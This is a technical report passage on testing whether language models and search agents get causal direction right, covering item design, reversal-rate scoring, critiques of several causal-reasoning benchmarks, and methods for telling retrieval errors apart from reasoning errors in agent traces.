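1. List every step that looks wrong, including small slips.
2. Draw arrows between steps. An earlier step gets an arrow to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without it and the earlier step was enough to bring it about.
3. Use this graph and the whole log to propose a decisive error.
4. Follow the arrows forward and backward from that step. For each candidate, replace the log up to that point with a corrected version, keep the rest, and predict how the task would have ended.

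The rule that arrows run from earlier to later steps works better here than for alerts. In a log of messages sent in turn, each entry appears when the agent writes it, so an arrow from a later step to an earlier one must be wrong. Deciding which earlier step mattered is still difficult. Wang and colleagues cite results on the Who&When benchmark, a set of logs from failed agent teams. The best earlier methods found the right step about 15% of the time in logs of 10 steps and almost never in logs of nearly 100. Wang and colleagues report that their own method, tested with six models, improved accuracy on this benchmark by up to 8.27%.

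The method takes the correct outcome as an input, which a team investigating a failed research task may not have. Its corrections are also imaginary, like the interventions in Roy and Parbhoo's procedure, because a language model predicts the new ending and nobody reruns the agents. The method keeps the rest of the log unchanged, which is a poor way to answer a counterfactual. The later agents were responding to the error, so they would have written something else after a correction. The standard three steps for counterfactuals require recomputing everything downstream of the change.

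Suspected causes are easier to test properly in agent teams than in most systems, because an engineer can restore the log to the suspected step, correct that step and let the agents continue from there. The agents may behave differently each time, so the engineer should run both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times and compare how often they succeed.

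## Writing test items that measure direction

A test of causal direction has to distinguish reversals from other wrong answers, such as denying that the events are linked or answering "yes" to every question. This requires at least two questions about each pair of events, and a set of stories in which the usual shortcuts give wrong answers.

### Choosing the pairs

The first step is to find or create pairs of events whose causal direction is known. The easiest way is to invent them, because the writer then decides which event caused the other. In a passage about an imaginary plant, for example, the writer can make a stuck valve the cause of a clogged filter. A team with a test system can also break one service on purpose and record which others fail. Particular events work better than general variables, because two variables can each influence the other.

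The next step is to remove the pairs that the model can answer without the passage. The test writer asks the questions on their own, several times and in different wordings, and drops a pair if the model keeps getting the direction right. Li and colleagues used a similar filter for METER. They gave three strong models each pair of events without its passage, asked whether the events were causally related, and kept the pair only if all three answered no. Together with a length check and a human review, this removed over 90% of the initial pool and left 6,372 pairs.

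A filter like this concentrates labeling mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 pairs have a wrong label and the models recognize 90% of the genuine links. Then 98 of the 980 correctly labeled pairs survive the filter. Models seldom recognize a link that isn't there, so perhaps 18 of the 20 mislabeled pairs survive too. The share of wrong labels has risen from 2% to about 16%. This share will rise whenever models recognize true links more readily than false ones, so people should check the labels after filtering, not before.

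Renaming things is another way to limit prior knowledge. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) replaced a familiar term in each passage with an invented one, so that "artificial intelligence" became "synthetica cognita". Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at judging causal chains rose from 48% to 93%, and this held across three repeats of the experiment. GPT-5 stayed at 48%. Renaming doesn't replace the filter, though, because one new name leaves most of a passage recognizable.

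### Two tellings and two questions

Each story should have a forward version, which starts with the cause, and a backward version, which starts with the effect. Older models did much worse on backward stories, so a test with only forward stories would have missed most of their errors.

If the events are invented, the writer can also swap the cause and the effect. For example, a stuck valve could clog a filter, or a clogged filter could make a valve stick. This gives four short passages, and the table shows the answers that two bad habits would produce for each.

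| Passage | True direction | Model that takes the first event mentioned as the cause | Model that always expects valves to clog filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve stuck, and this clogged the filter. | valve → filter | Right | Right |
| The filter clogged as a result of the valve sticking. | valve → filter | Reversed | Right |
| The filter clogged, and this made the valve stick. | filter → valve | Right | Reversed |
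| The valve stuck as a result of the filter clogging. | filter → valve | Reversed | Reversed |

Each habit gives two right answers and two reversals, so the total score is the same and only the pattern of answers shows which habit the model has. A test made up only of passages like the first would reveal neither habit. The swap can't be used with real incident reports, because the writer can't change what happened, so the filter on prior knowledge matters more for them.

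The wording of a test item must not give the answer away. For *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) removed pronouns from their sentence pairs. They wrote "The child spit the coffee out" instead of "The child spit it out", because "it" would show that the sentence about the coffee came first.

After each passage, the tester asks both "Did the valve sticking cause the filter to clog?" and "Did the filter clogging cause the valve to stick?" The tester asks them in separate conversations because the model may otherwise adjust its second answer to fit its first.

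### Reversed options and unlinked pairs

In a multiple-choice version, the reversed option should use the same words as the right one. "The stuck valve caused the clogged filter" and "The clogged filter caused the stuck valve" differ only in direction, so a model can't choose between them by length, vocabulary or familiarity with the passage. The item also needs the options "Neither caused the other" and "The passage doesn't say", and the order of all four options should be shuffled.

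METER includes a reversed option in its questions, but the wording often seems to differ from the right answer in more than direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the options, with instructions to match the right answer in style and length but not to reuse its words. One sample question asks what will happen if the Pope orders Catholic prelates in Cyprus to share income with Greek Orthodox bishops. In the reversed option, the bishops' successful appeal to the king causes the Pope to issue the order. No such appeal appears in the passage, so a model can reject the option as made up without considering the direction of causation.

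The test also needs unlinked pairs, for which the right answer to both questions is "no". Without them, a model can assume that one event always caused the other and only has to guess which. The unlinked events should belong to the same topic as the linked ones, and some pairs should have a common cause, like the fans and the pump in a heat wave. Miliani and colleagues checked that the words in their unrelated sentence pairs were as strongly associated in ordinary text as the words in their causal pairs. Otherwise, a model could have spotted the unrelated pairs by vocabulary alone.

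Finally, at least two readers who haven't seen the answer key should check the labels by reading each passage and marking the causal direction themselves, with "neither" and "the passage doesn't say" as possible answers. Showing them the key and asking whether they agree is less useful, because a plausible label is easy to approve.

### Scoring 200 linked pairs

Suppose a model has answered both questions about 200 linked pairs, and in each pair X is the true cause and Y is the effect.

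| "Does X cause Y?" | "Does Y cause X?" | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 120 | Right |
| No | Yes | 30 | Reversed |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | No single direction |
| No | No | 10 | Link denied |

An evaluator can summarize these answers in three ways:

- Forward question alone: (120 + 40) / 200 = 80%
- Both questions right: 120 / 200 = 60%
- Reversal rate: 30 / (120 + 30) = 20%

The 80% score counts as correct the 40 pairs for which the model said "yes" to both the forward question and the reversed one, such as whether the clogged filter jammed the valve. A model that always says "yes" would score 100% on the forward questions.

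Requiring both answers to be right removes that advantage, but the 60% score doesn't show how the model failed on the other 80 pairs. Another model could score 60% with 80 reversals, or with none. A model with 80 reversals needs different fixes from one with none, and is far more likely to send an engineer to the wrong machine.

The reversal rate measures errors in direction but leaves out the 50 pairs for which the model didn't choose a single direction. A model that answered "yes" to both questions for 199 pairs and got the last pair right would have a reversal rate of 0%. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of pairs for which the model chose exactly one direction, which here is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

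A model that flipped a coin for every answer would get about 50% of the forward questions right, get both questions right in 25% of pairs and have a reversal rate of 50%. A test with 150 pairs also couldn't show that a model with a reversal rate of 17% was better than one with a rate of 20% (30 reversals), because the 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from about 14% to 27%.

The unlinked pairs help explain the 40 double "yes" answers. If the model also answers "yes" to both questions for about 20% of the unlinked pairs, it probably just tends to agree. If it almost never does, it seems to recognize that linked events are connected without identifying which one is the cause.

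Forward and backward stories need separate scores. If nearly all the reversals come from backward stories, the model is treating whichever event is mentioned first as the cause. An overall reversal rate of 20% would then understate the problem for an agent that reads incident reports written from the symptom back to the fault.

### An answer key with the arrow reversed

A label can itself be reversed. One sample item in the appendix of the METER paper concerns Aimery, who ruled Cyprus in the 1190s. According to the passage, two envoys from Henry VI reached the island in April or May 1196, and Aimery "may have adopted the title of king around that time, because" Pope Celestine was already calling him king in a letter that December.

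This "because" is most naturally read as evidential. The letter is the historian's reason for dating the title to around the spring, since a man whom the Pope calls king in December has presumably taken the title by then. The letter can't have caused something that happened seven or eight months earlier.

The item asks why Aimery adopted the title around April or May. The answer key gives option E, that the Pope called him king in the December letter. Option C says that Aimery's assumption of the title led the Pope to call him king. Each question has one distractor of each of four types, and the other three wrong options here fit the other types, so option C must be the "causal reversal".

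None of the five options is strictly right, because the passage never says why Aimery took the title. But only option C gives a plausible causal direction between the two events. On this reading, a model that understood the passage and chose option C would be marked as having reversed cause and effect, while a model that took whatever follows "because" as the cause would be marked correct. This one printed item doesn't show how many other METER items have the same fault.

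The item could have got through for several reasons. Li and colleagues took their cause-and-effect pairs from four existing datasets and produced the questions with templates and prompts that relied on the annotated direction without checking it. The question also left out "may have", the best clue that the historian was making an inference. The filter on prior knowledge would have kept the pair, since a model shown only the two events has good reason to say that the letter didn't cause the earlier title. Three annotators then reviewed each item and decided by majority vote. Their instructions required the right answer to be accurate and to come from the passage, but option E looks right at a glance because it restates a fact that follows the word "because" in the passage. The annotators' agreement was substantial (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but people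 can agree on a wrong label.

Several cheap checks would catch this item:

- Write down when each event happened, and flag every item in which the cause comes after the effect.
- Replace "because" with "and we can tell because". If the sentence keeps its meaning, the clause after it gives evidence. "May have", "must have" and "already" are good reasons to try this.
- Imagine preventing the supposed cause. If the Pope had never sent the letter, Aimery would still have taken the title in the spring.
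- Compare the key with arrows drawn by readers who haven't seen it.
- Reread every item on which several strong models choose the same "wrong" option, especially if it is the reversed one.

Rewording an item can also turn a correct label into a reversed one. The METER paper quotes an example about a flying reptile called Caulkicephalus from WikiWhy, one of its source datasets. The labelled cause is the animal's rounded snout, and the labelled effect is that it "is placed within" one of two families. The label is correct because scientists classified the animal based on its snout. If an editor changed "is placed within" to "belongs to", the label would have cause and effect reversed, because an animal's ancestry explains its snout.

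Imagining an intervention also reveals a mistake in the *CausalityCheck* paper. The paper describes a model that reads a story about working hours and concludes that having less hair improves performance. The paper rightly objects that shaving everyone's head wouldn't help. But it gives the correct chain as working hours → amount of hair → performance, and in that chain, shaving people's heads would change their performance. The story makes sense only if working hours affect hair and performance separately.

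Label errors matter more as models improve. If a share e of the labels are reversed and the model truly reverses a share r of the pairs, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

measured reversal rate = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

If 5% of the labels in the answer key are reversed, a model that actually reverses 20% of the pairs appears to reverse 23%, which is a tolerable error. A model that actually reverses 2% appears to reverse 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of those apparent reversals are correct answers that the key marks wrong.

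### What four published tests measure

Test writers might consider using one of several recent benchmarks intended to separate causal reasoning from word association, instead of writing new items. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains questions about causal structures among three events. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tests whether a model can judge if one statement explains another. The table compares these two with *CausalityCheck* and *ExpliCa*.

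| Benchmark | What the model decides | Main result | Does it isolate direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFlip | Whether a stated causal structure holds among three events | 53–63% for a small model without extra training, 76–90% with the best training | No |
| CLEAR-3K | Whether a reason explains an assertion | Correlation with the right answers levels off at 0.55 | No |
| CausalityCheck | Whether a causal chain is correct (one of four tasks) | 43–77% across 18 models | No, judging by its printed examples |
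| ExpliCa | Which connective best joins two sentences | Even the top models struggle to reach 80% | Partly |

*CausalFlip* consists of pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether the increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon ("no"), and the second is whether the monsoon will cause both ("yes"). Other pairs use the same templates with the answers swapped, so a model can't learn that one template always means "yes".

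This is a good test for spurious links, but no question simply swaps the cause and the effect. A model that reverses every causal link would treat umbrella sales and traffic jams as causes of the monsoon, so it would answer "no" to both questions above. It would also answer "no" for every other structure in the benchmark, scoring about 50%. A model that found no causal links at all would give the same answers, so the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

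Wang and colleagues also split each pair of questions between the training data and the test, so that a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would always be wrong. They tried this on one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. After training on answers alone, its accuracy on common-cause questions was 52.4%, compared with 52.9% before. The model hadn't learned the structure, but it can't have been copying much either, or it would have scored far below 50%. Training on written reasoning steps raised its accuracy to 89.2%. Those steps followed fixed formulas, such as one stating that there is no causal path from X to Y, so the model may have learned which formula suits which events.

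*CLEAR-3K* consists of 3,008 school questions, each with an assertion and a reason. In one, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls posture and the reason is that the medulla controls coughing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing:

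MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)).

On questions where both statements were true, Qwen3-14B accepted 938 valid explanations (TP) and rejected 237 (FN), and it accepted 169 invalid ones (FP) and rejected 546 (TN). These counts give a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.55, the highest score any model reached on such questions in the main results.

Reporting acceptance and rejection separately was a good decision, because a single accuracy figure would have hidden a shift from mostly rejecting explanations to mostly accepting them as model size increased. The smallest Llama model accepted 12% of the valid explanations and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, while the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 85% and rejected 64%.

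The benchmark doesn't test whether the assertion explains the reason, so a model that treats explanation as working in both directions loses no points. An evaluator could add this reversed question to the 1,177 items with valid explanations, after removing those whose explanations aren't causal. Mathematics is the largest subject, with 763 of the 3,008 questions. In one of them, the reason given for an angle being 110° is the rule that two angles on a straight line add up to 180°. The rule is a reason to believe that the angle is 110°, but nobody can change the rule to see whether the angle changes.

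*CausalityCheck* has 8,920 items. In its chain-judging task, the model sees a passage, a question with its answer, and a causal chain, and decides whether the chain is correct. The wrong chains printed in the paper end differently from the right ones. For example, in the right chain, a surge of interest in AI leads to more media coverage, then criticism of the hype, then greater responsibility for the media. In the wrong one, the coverage leads to more articles and a better understanding of the technology. All the arrows run forward in time, so a model can reject the wrong chain because the passage doesn't mention its ending.

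Li, Duo and colleagues measure "causal chain errors" by subtracting a model's score at judging causal chains from its score at judging whether a passage contains sufficient information to answer a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.3% at judging sufficiency and 59.5% at judging chains, a gap of 22.8 points. Grok 4 scored 71.7% and 76.8%, and they conclude from the negative gap that it made no causal chain errors, even though it misjudged 23% of the chains. The chain-judging score alone is more informative because the gap compares two different skills. Most models' chain-judging scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

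*ExpliCa* comes closest to measuring direction. It has 600 pairs of sentences, such as "The coffee was bitter" and "The child spit the coffee out". Miliani and colleagues joined each pair in both orders with each of four connectives, which gives 4,800 items. "So" makes the first sentence the cause, "because" makes the second sentence the cause, and "then" and "after" indicate only the order in time. Fifteen native English speakers rated the acceptability of each item, and the connective they rated highest became the right answer.

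Seven models then had to rate the items or choose a connective. GPT-4o did best. The models often confused order in time with causation, and sentence order strongly affected their results. These accuracy figures aren't reversal rates, because choosing "then" instead of "so" lowers the score as much as choosing "because" does, even though "then" keeps the events in the right order. A reversal rate is easy to compute from the individual answers, as the share of wrong choices among items where both the right connective and the model's choice are "so" or "because".

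The labels need some care, because people rated whether the sentences sounded acceptable, not what caused what. A rater might well accept "The coffee was bitter, because the child spit the coffee out" as a reasonable inference about the coffee. Every pair appears in both orders, so there would be equal numbers of "so" and "because" labels if swapping the sentences always swapped the label. There are 820 items labeled "so" and 876 labeled "because", which suggests some inconsistency of this kind. An evaluator reusing the data should keep only the pairs whose label switches between "so" and "because" when the sentences are swapped.

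## Separating causal reasoning errors from retrieval errors

A test item gives the model the relevant passage, but a deployed agent has to find it first. When an agent blames the wrong service, it may have made a retrieval error, where it never received the decisive evidence, or a causal reasoning error, where it had the evidence and still got the causal link wrong. Better search only fixes retrieval errors. A single accuracy figure for the whole agent doesn't distinguish between the two.

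### One question under five conditions

An evaluator can separate these errors by asking the same question several times and changing only what the model reads. In the shop from the earlier example, an update made the orders database leak memory, and the checkout service timed out as a result. The evaluator could ask whether restarting the checkout service would have stopped the database's memory from filling up, and the right answer would be no.

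| Condition | What the model gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The question alone | A right answer suggests that the question doesn't need the documents |
| Own search | The question and tools for searching the shop's records | How the whole agent performs |
| Supplied evidence | The question and the decisive passages | Whether the model can answer once it has the evidence |
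| Supplied evidence among distractors | The same passages, mixed with others on the same subject that don't settle the question | Whether the model can pick out the evidence |
| Links stated | "The update caused the leak, the leak slowed the database, and the slow database made checkout time out" | Whether the model can use causal links it doesn't have to work out |

If a model gives the same reversed answer with the passage and in the no-documents condition, it is probably relying on prior knowledge.

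A passage is decisive if a careful reader could tell the causal direction from it. A person has to check this by hand, because automatic checks usually apply a weaker test. For example, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) required the supplied text to contain the right answer word for word. That makes sense when the answer is a name or a date, but a log line such as "database memory high, checkout unavailable" names both events without showing which caused the other.

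Each condition also needs a fresh conversation. If an agent has already blamed the checkout service, asking it again in the same conversation also tests how readily it revises its answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models passages containing the answer, sometimes after showing them a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier without any evidence. Nvidia's Nemotron was right 73.2% of the time with no earlier answer in the conversation, 57.2% when its own wrong answer appeared as a confident statement, and 40.3% when the user insisted on that wrong answer. The other three models' accuracy barely changed after their own confident answer, though gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4% when the user insisted.

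### Where 80 errors come from

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions like the one about the shop. It gets 120 right with its own search, 150 with supplied evidence and 184 with the links stated. Subtraction divides up the 80 errors it made with its own search:

- Retrieval: 150 − 120 = 30
- Reading the direction from the passages: 184 − 150 = 34
- Using the direction once it is known: 200 − 184 = 16

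On these figures, perfect search would remove fewer than half of the errors. In the 16 cases, the model has been told that the leak slowed the database but still says that restarting checkout would have stopped the leak. The 34 may include missed links as well as reversals, because stating the links corrects both. Asking about each direction separately, as in the previous section, shows how many are reversals.

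The distractor condition can divide the 30 errors further. If the agent gets 140 right when the evidence is mixed with distractors, about 20 of the 30 errors come from failing to retrieve the evidence and about 10 from the distractors retrieved with it. Strictly, those 10 are reasoning errors, because the agent had the decisive passage.

### Why the differences mislead

Subtraction assumes that every question the agent gets right under one condition stays right under the next, which seldom happens. The same totals could come from these answers:

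| Own search | Supplied evidence | Links stated | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 105 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 29 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

Here, supplying the evidence corrected 42 of the 80 errors but made 12 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 30. Stating the links corrected another 29 errors, and 9 questions stayed wrong throughout. Retrieval therefore accounts for more than half of the errors, rather than the three eighths calculated from the net gain, which might change what a team fixes first.

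A right answer can turn wrong for several reasons. The agent's own search may have found a clearer page than the one the evaluator chose, or the agent may have guessed, which gives the right answer half the time on yes-or-no questions.

A net difference of zero can hide many changed answers. When Pagadala and colleagues replayed Qwen3.5's own confident wrong answer to it, the model lost 10 right answers out of 285 and gained 10 others. Nemotron lost 102 out of 523 and gained 18. However, the study sampled only one answer per question in each condition, with some randomness, so Qwen's 20 changes might have happened anyway. An evaluator should run each condition several times to see how many answers change when nothing else does, because only changes beyond that number suggest that the evidence had an effect.

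### Judging a single trace

Reviewers often have only one failed run to examine. The simplest rule is to check in the trace whether the decisive passage was in the model's input before it answered. If it was, the failure is a causal reasoning error, and if it wasn't, the failure is probably a retrieval error.

A page listed in the search results doesn't count as in view, because the agent may never open it. Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer at the top of the first results for two search agents, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. A tool may also shorten a long page and leave out the part that matters. Pagadala and colleagues therefore recommend that a trace record the queries, the documents listed, the versions opened, the exact passages that entered the input, the reason the agent stopped and its final answer.

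The label "retrieval error" is provisional until the question is rerun with the passage supplied, because a missing passage isn't always the reason for a wrong answer. In the example above, the agent still answered 38 questions wrong when it had the evidence. If the passage was missing from some of the original runs on those questions, the rule would label those runs retrieval errors, even though better search would not have helped.

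Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, propose a more detailed order of diagnosis for agents that search while they reason:

1. Is the answer right in substance but in the wrong form? Then it is a format error.
2. If not, does the retrieved evidence contain the facts that support the correct answer? If it does, the failure is a reasoning error, and it starts at the first reasoning step that goes wrong.
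3. If the evidence is insufficient, was the search query sensible? A sensible query that brought back the wrong documents is a retriever error. A query that was vague, or that rested on a false assumption, is a search error.

When a trace contains several errors, the earliest one decides the label.

Distinguishing retriever errors from search errors is useful for causal questions because reversing cause and effect can lead an agent to search in the wrong place. An agent that decides early that the checkout service is at fault will search the checkout logs and never look at the database's memory. Under the simple rule, this counts as a retrieval error because the decisive record is missing from the agent's input, but the agent missed the record because it had already reversed cause and effect. A reviewer should read the reasoning just before the first bad query as well as the final answer.

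Jiao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, label 3,131 failed traces from small-model agents answering factual questions that take several steps:

| Label | Traces | Share | Agreement of a smaller diagnosis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | 376 | 12% | 94.9% |
| Reasoning error | 420 | 13% | 70.7% |
| Retriever error | 1,633 | 52% | 89.1% |
| Search error | 702 | 22% | 62.0% |

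About three quarters of these failures involved missing evidence. The proportion may be different for causal diagnosis, where an agent can have all the alerts and still misread them. In some of their runs, Riddell and colleagues gave the model every alert, and most of the diagnoses were still wrong.

The labels are also uncertain, because the last column compares one model's labels with another model's, not with people's. On the 587 traces where the two models disagreed, choosing a repair by the smaller model's label fixed the failure 17.2% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the larger model's label. One would expect a bigger gain if the larger model's labels were much more accurate, although the repairs for retriever and search errors overlap a lot, which would shrink it. None of the labels show whether a causal claim reversed cause and effect.

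### When the source has the cause backwards

Sometimes the agent finds a relevant passage and reads it correctly, but gives a wrong answer because the passage is wrong. Suppose the engineer on duty wrote in the incident report that repeated requests from checkout filled up the database's memory, when in fact the full memory caused the repeated requests. An agent that repeats the report's claim reverses cause and effect, but the error comes from the report.

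The five conditions can misclassify an inherited error. The agent may answer incorrectly when the evaluator supplies the incident report as the decisive passage, but correctly when the evaluator states the true links. Subtraction counts this as a failure to read the direction from the passage, even though the agent read it correctly. The order of diagnosis in *Doctor-RAG* would instead attribute the error to the search, because the report doesn't support the correct answer and so counts as insufficient evidence.

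To avoid this, someone should check that every supplied passage gives the same causal direction as the answer key. If they disagree, an independent record, such as the measurements of the database's memory, can show which is right. Sometimes the key is wrong, as in the METER item that treats a pope's letter as the cause of an earlier royal title.

A reviewer with a single trace can check whether anything else in the agent's input contradicted the source. If the input also included the memory measurements, the agent had reason to doubt the engineer, and repeating the report was also a reasoning error. If the agent had only the report, the organization needs to correct it, and until then a better model would probably repeat the same mistake. The studies in this section have no separate category for inherited errors, so they don't show how common these errors are.

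### METER: errors with the passage in view

METER, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, always gives models the passage they are asked about, so none of the models' errors can come from retrieval. It has 4,145 passages, averaging about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Every passage comes with one question about a cause or an effect, one about an intervention and one counterfactual, for a total of 12,435 questions.

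Each question has one correct option and four wrong ones: a true but irrelevant fact from the passage, a claim with no basis in the passage, a claim that contradicts the passage or the question, and a causal reversal. Because each wrong option is a different kind of mistake, a model's choice shows which kind it made.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best models in the test, correctly answered 93.5% of the questions about causes and effects, 81.9% of those about interventions and 73.1% of those about counterfactuals. Five students who answered the questions for 100 of the passages scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% on the same three types.

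Li and colleagues report each kind of mistake as a share of a model's errors. For someone deciding how far to trust an answer, the share of all questions is more useful. Gemini 3 Pro missed 6.5% of the questions about causes and effects, and 10.37% of those errors were reversals, so it reversed cause and effect in about 0.7% of them (6.5% × 10.37%). The same calculation for the rest gives:

| Gemini 3 Pro's answer | Causes and effects | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
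|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Unfounded claim | 1.5% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| Contradiction | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Causal reversal | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

If the model had picked its wrong options at random, a quarter of its errors would have been reversals. The actual share was between 6% and 15%. Contradictions were slightly rarer than reversals on the first two kinds of question. The low share of reversals may mean that the model is fairly good at judging causal direction. It may also mean that many reversed options were easy to reject for other reasons, as the sample item about the Pope's decree suggests.

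The 0.7% is also only about 28 questions, so two or three dozen items with reversed answer keys could account for all of them.

The published error counts don't quite match the published accuracies. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.5% on the counterfactuals, which implies about 1,220 errors out of 4,145, but the error analysis includes 1,395. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on interventions implies about 1,930 errors, but the analysis includes 2,046. The accuracies are averages over three runs, which might explain part of the gap if the counts come from one run. The largest gap is about 14%, and an error of that size would change the 2.6% in the table to about 3%, which wouldn't alter the overall pattern.

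Model size affected how well the models used causal links much more than how well they read them. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both scored about 87% on causes and effects, but on counterfactuals the smaller model scored 43.3% and the larger one 61.1%. In terms of the five conditions, a larger model seems to need less help once it has the links but may need just as much help to read them.

Some of the drop on the harder questions could be due to flaws in the questions themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, and some go well beyond the passage. In the item about the Pope's decree, the right answer is that the Catholic bishops will use the payments to pressure the Orthodox bishops into accepting their authority. The passage doesn't mention any such pressure, so a model could reasonably reject this option as unfounded. But the students scored over 90%, so most of the answers can't be that debatable.

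In another test, the authors blocked the direct path from the decisive sentences to the answer options in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B, where the model seemed to combine the two. Accuracy on causes and effects fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, while accuracy on interventions stayed at about 53%. They conclude that the model answers intervention questions largely from what it already knows. This is plausible, but information from the passage could also have reached the options indirectly, through the words of the question. A simpler check would be to ask the finished questions without any passage. The authors did remove pairs of events that models could link without the passage, but they did so before creating the questions.

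### More evidence, more reversals

In the METER experiment most useful for this report, described in an appendix, Li and colleagues marked the decisive sentences in 500 passages and repeated them at the end of the prompt. Three small models answered all three kinds of question with and without the repeated sentences. Both versions of the prompt included the full passage, so the experiment shows the effect of someone pointing a model to the evidence rather than of a search finding it.

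Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points. Reversals rose in all nine comparisons as well:

| Reversals, without → with the added sentences | Causes and effects | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 → 11 | 22 → 35 | 11 → 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 4 | 13 → 22 | 8 → 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 → 46 | 26 → 37 | 41 → 49 |

In total, reversals rose from 164 to 238 out of about 4,500 answers, while total errors fell from 1,720 to 1,640. Some of the nine individual increases are small enough to be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain an increase in all nine cases.

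The paper suggests that the added sentences draw a model's attention to certain words without making their order any clearer. A reversed option tends to use the same words as the evidence, so the model becomes more likely to choose it. This fits the habits described earlier, such as relying on the order in which a text mentions two events.

Another possibility is that the added sentences exposed an existing weakness in judging causal direction, rather than making the model worse at it. Without them, the model might have missed a question by choosing an irrelevant fact, and so never got as far as deciding which event was the cause. Once it knows which two events matter, it sometimes gets the direction wrong.

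The published totals fit either account. Errors other than reversals fell by 154, reversals rose by 74 and right answers rose by 80. The simplest ways to get these numbers are:

| Change in the answer | If right answers became reversals | If other errors became reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Other error → right | 154 | 80 |
| Other error → reversal | 0 | 74 |
| Right → reversal | 74 | 0 |

Telling these apart would require published answers to each question with and without the added sentences. If many answers changed from right to reversed, that would be evidence against the weakness having been there all along. Changes from other errors to reversals would be inconclusive, because shared words could also lead a model to switch from an irrelevant fact to a reversed option. A further test could reword the added sentences to share as few words as possible with the reversed option. If reversals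 still rose as much, word overlap would be a poor explanation.

Whichever account is right, a team that improves its agent's search shouldn't assume that reversals will fall along with the other errors. In this experiment, reversals rose from 9.5% to 14.5% of the errors.

### Distractors and stated concepts

The closest published match to the five conditions is DeR², a benchmark by Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. It doesn't use causal questions. Doctoral students wrote hard questions based on recent theoretical papers, and for each one they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas. They also put together a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average, some containing the concepts and some merely on the same topic. Fourteen models answered under four conditions, with these average scores:

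| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No documents | 55.9% |
| Relevant documents | 62.9% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% |
| Concepts stated outright | 75.4% |

Stating the concepts instead of leaving the models to find them in the relevant documents raised scores by 12.5 points. Adding distractors lowered scores by 11.7 points, which more than canceled the benefit of having documents. Twelve of the 14 models, all but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Even with every concept stated, the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so some of their errors came from failing to use the concepts correctly.

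Ying and colleagues explain the poor results with distractors as a failure to switch from remembered knowledge to the documents. Truncation may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. To fit the models' limits, their software cut long text to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. Theory papers are often longer than that, so the cut could have removed the theorem that a question needed. If the limit applied to a whole set of documents together, adding distractors would have pushed out relevant text as well. Any resulting error would be a retrieval error, even though the evaluators had supplied the document. A supplied-evidence condition should always include a check that the decisive passage is in the final prompt.

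The tested models also got more than half of the questions right with no documents, even though the students had kept a question only if an older model failed it three times without the concepts. Screening questions with one model doesn't guarantee that another model will need the evidence to answer them, so evaluators have to run the no-documents condition again for each model.

A model judge also sorted samples of 50 wrong answers by type of error, but these counts are hard to use. The judge was supposed to give each answer at least one label, but when the concepts were stated, it gave only about 22 labels per 50 answers.

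The same design would work for causal direction. The evaluator would state causal links instead of concepts and include the reversed link among the wrong answers, then compare reversal rates between conditions. The drop in reversals when the model receives stated links instead of relevant documents would show how many reversals come from misreading the documents.

### When an agent has the passage and keeps searching

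The search experiment by Pagadala and colleagues shows what can happen between finding a document and giving an answer. Their questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and they have factual answers, not causal ones. Qwen3.5 answered 25 questions and Nemotron 26, each with and without the earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The researchers compared the agents' unaided search with two kinds of help:

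| Help given | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| The page with the answer listed first | +22.0 points | +10.0 points |
| The decisive passage placed in the input | +57.1 points | +26.0 points |

Listing the page first helped the agents much less than giving them the passage, and Nemotron's gain from the higher listing could be due to chance. In a related test with 100 questions, showing the agents 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points but accuracy by only about 0.5 points. A passage therefore counts as "supplied" only if it is in the model's input. If the agent still has to find it, the condition still tests search.

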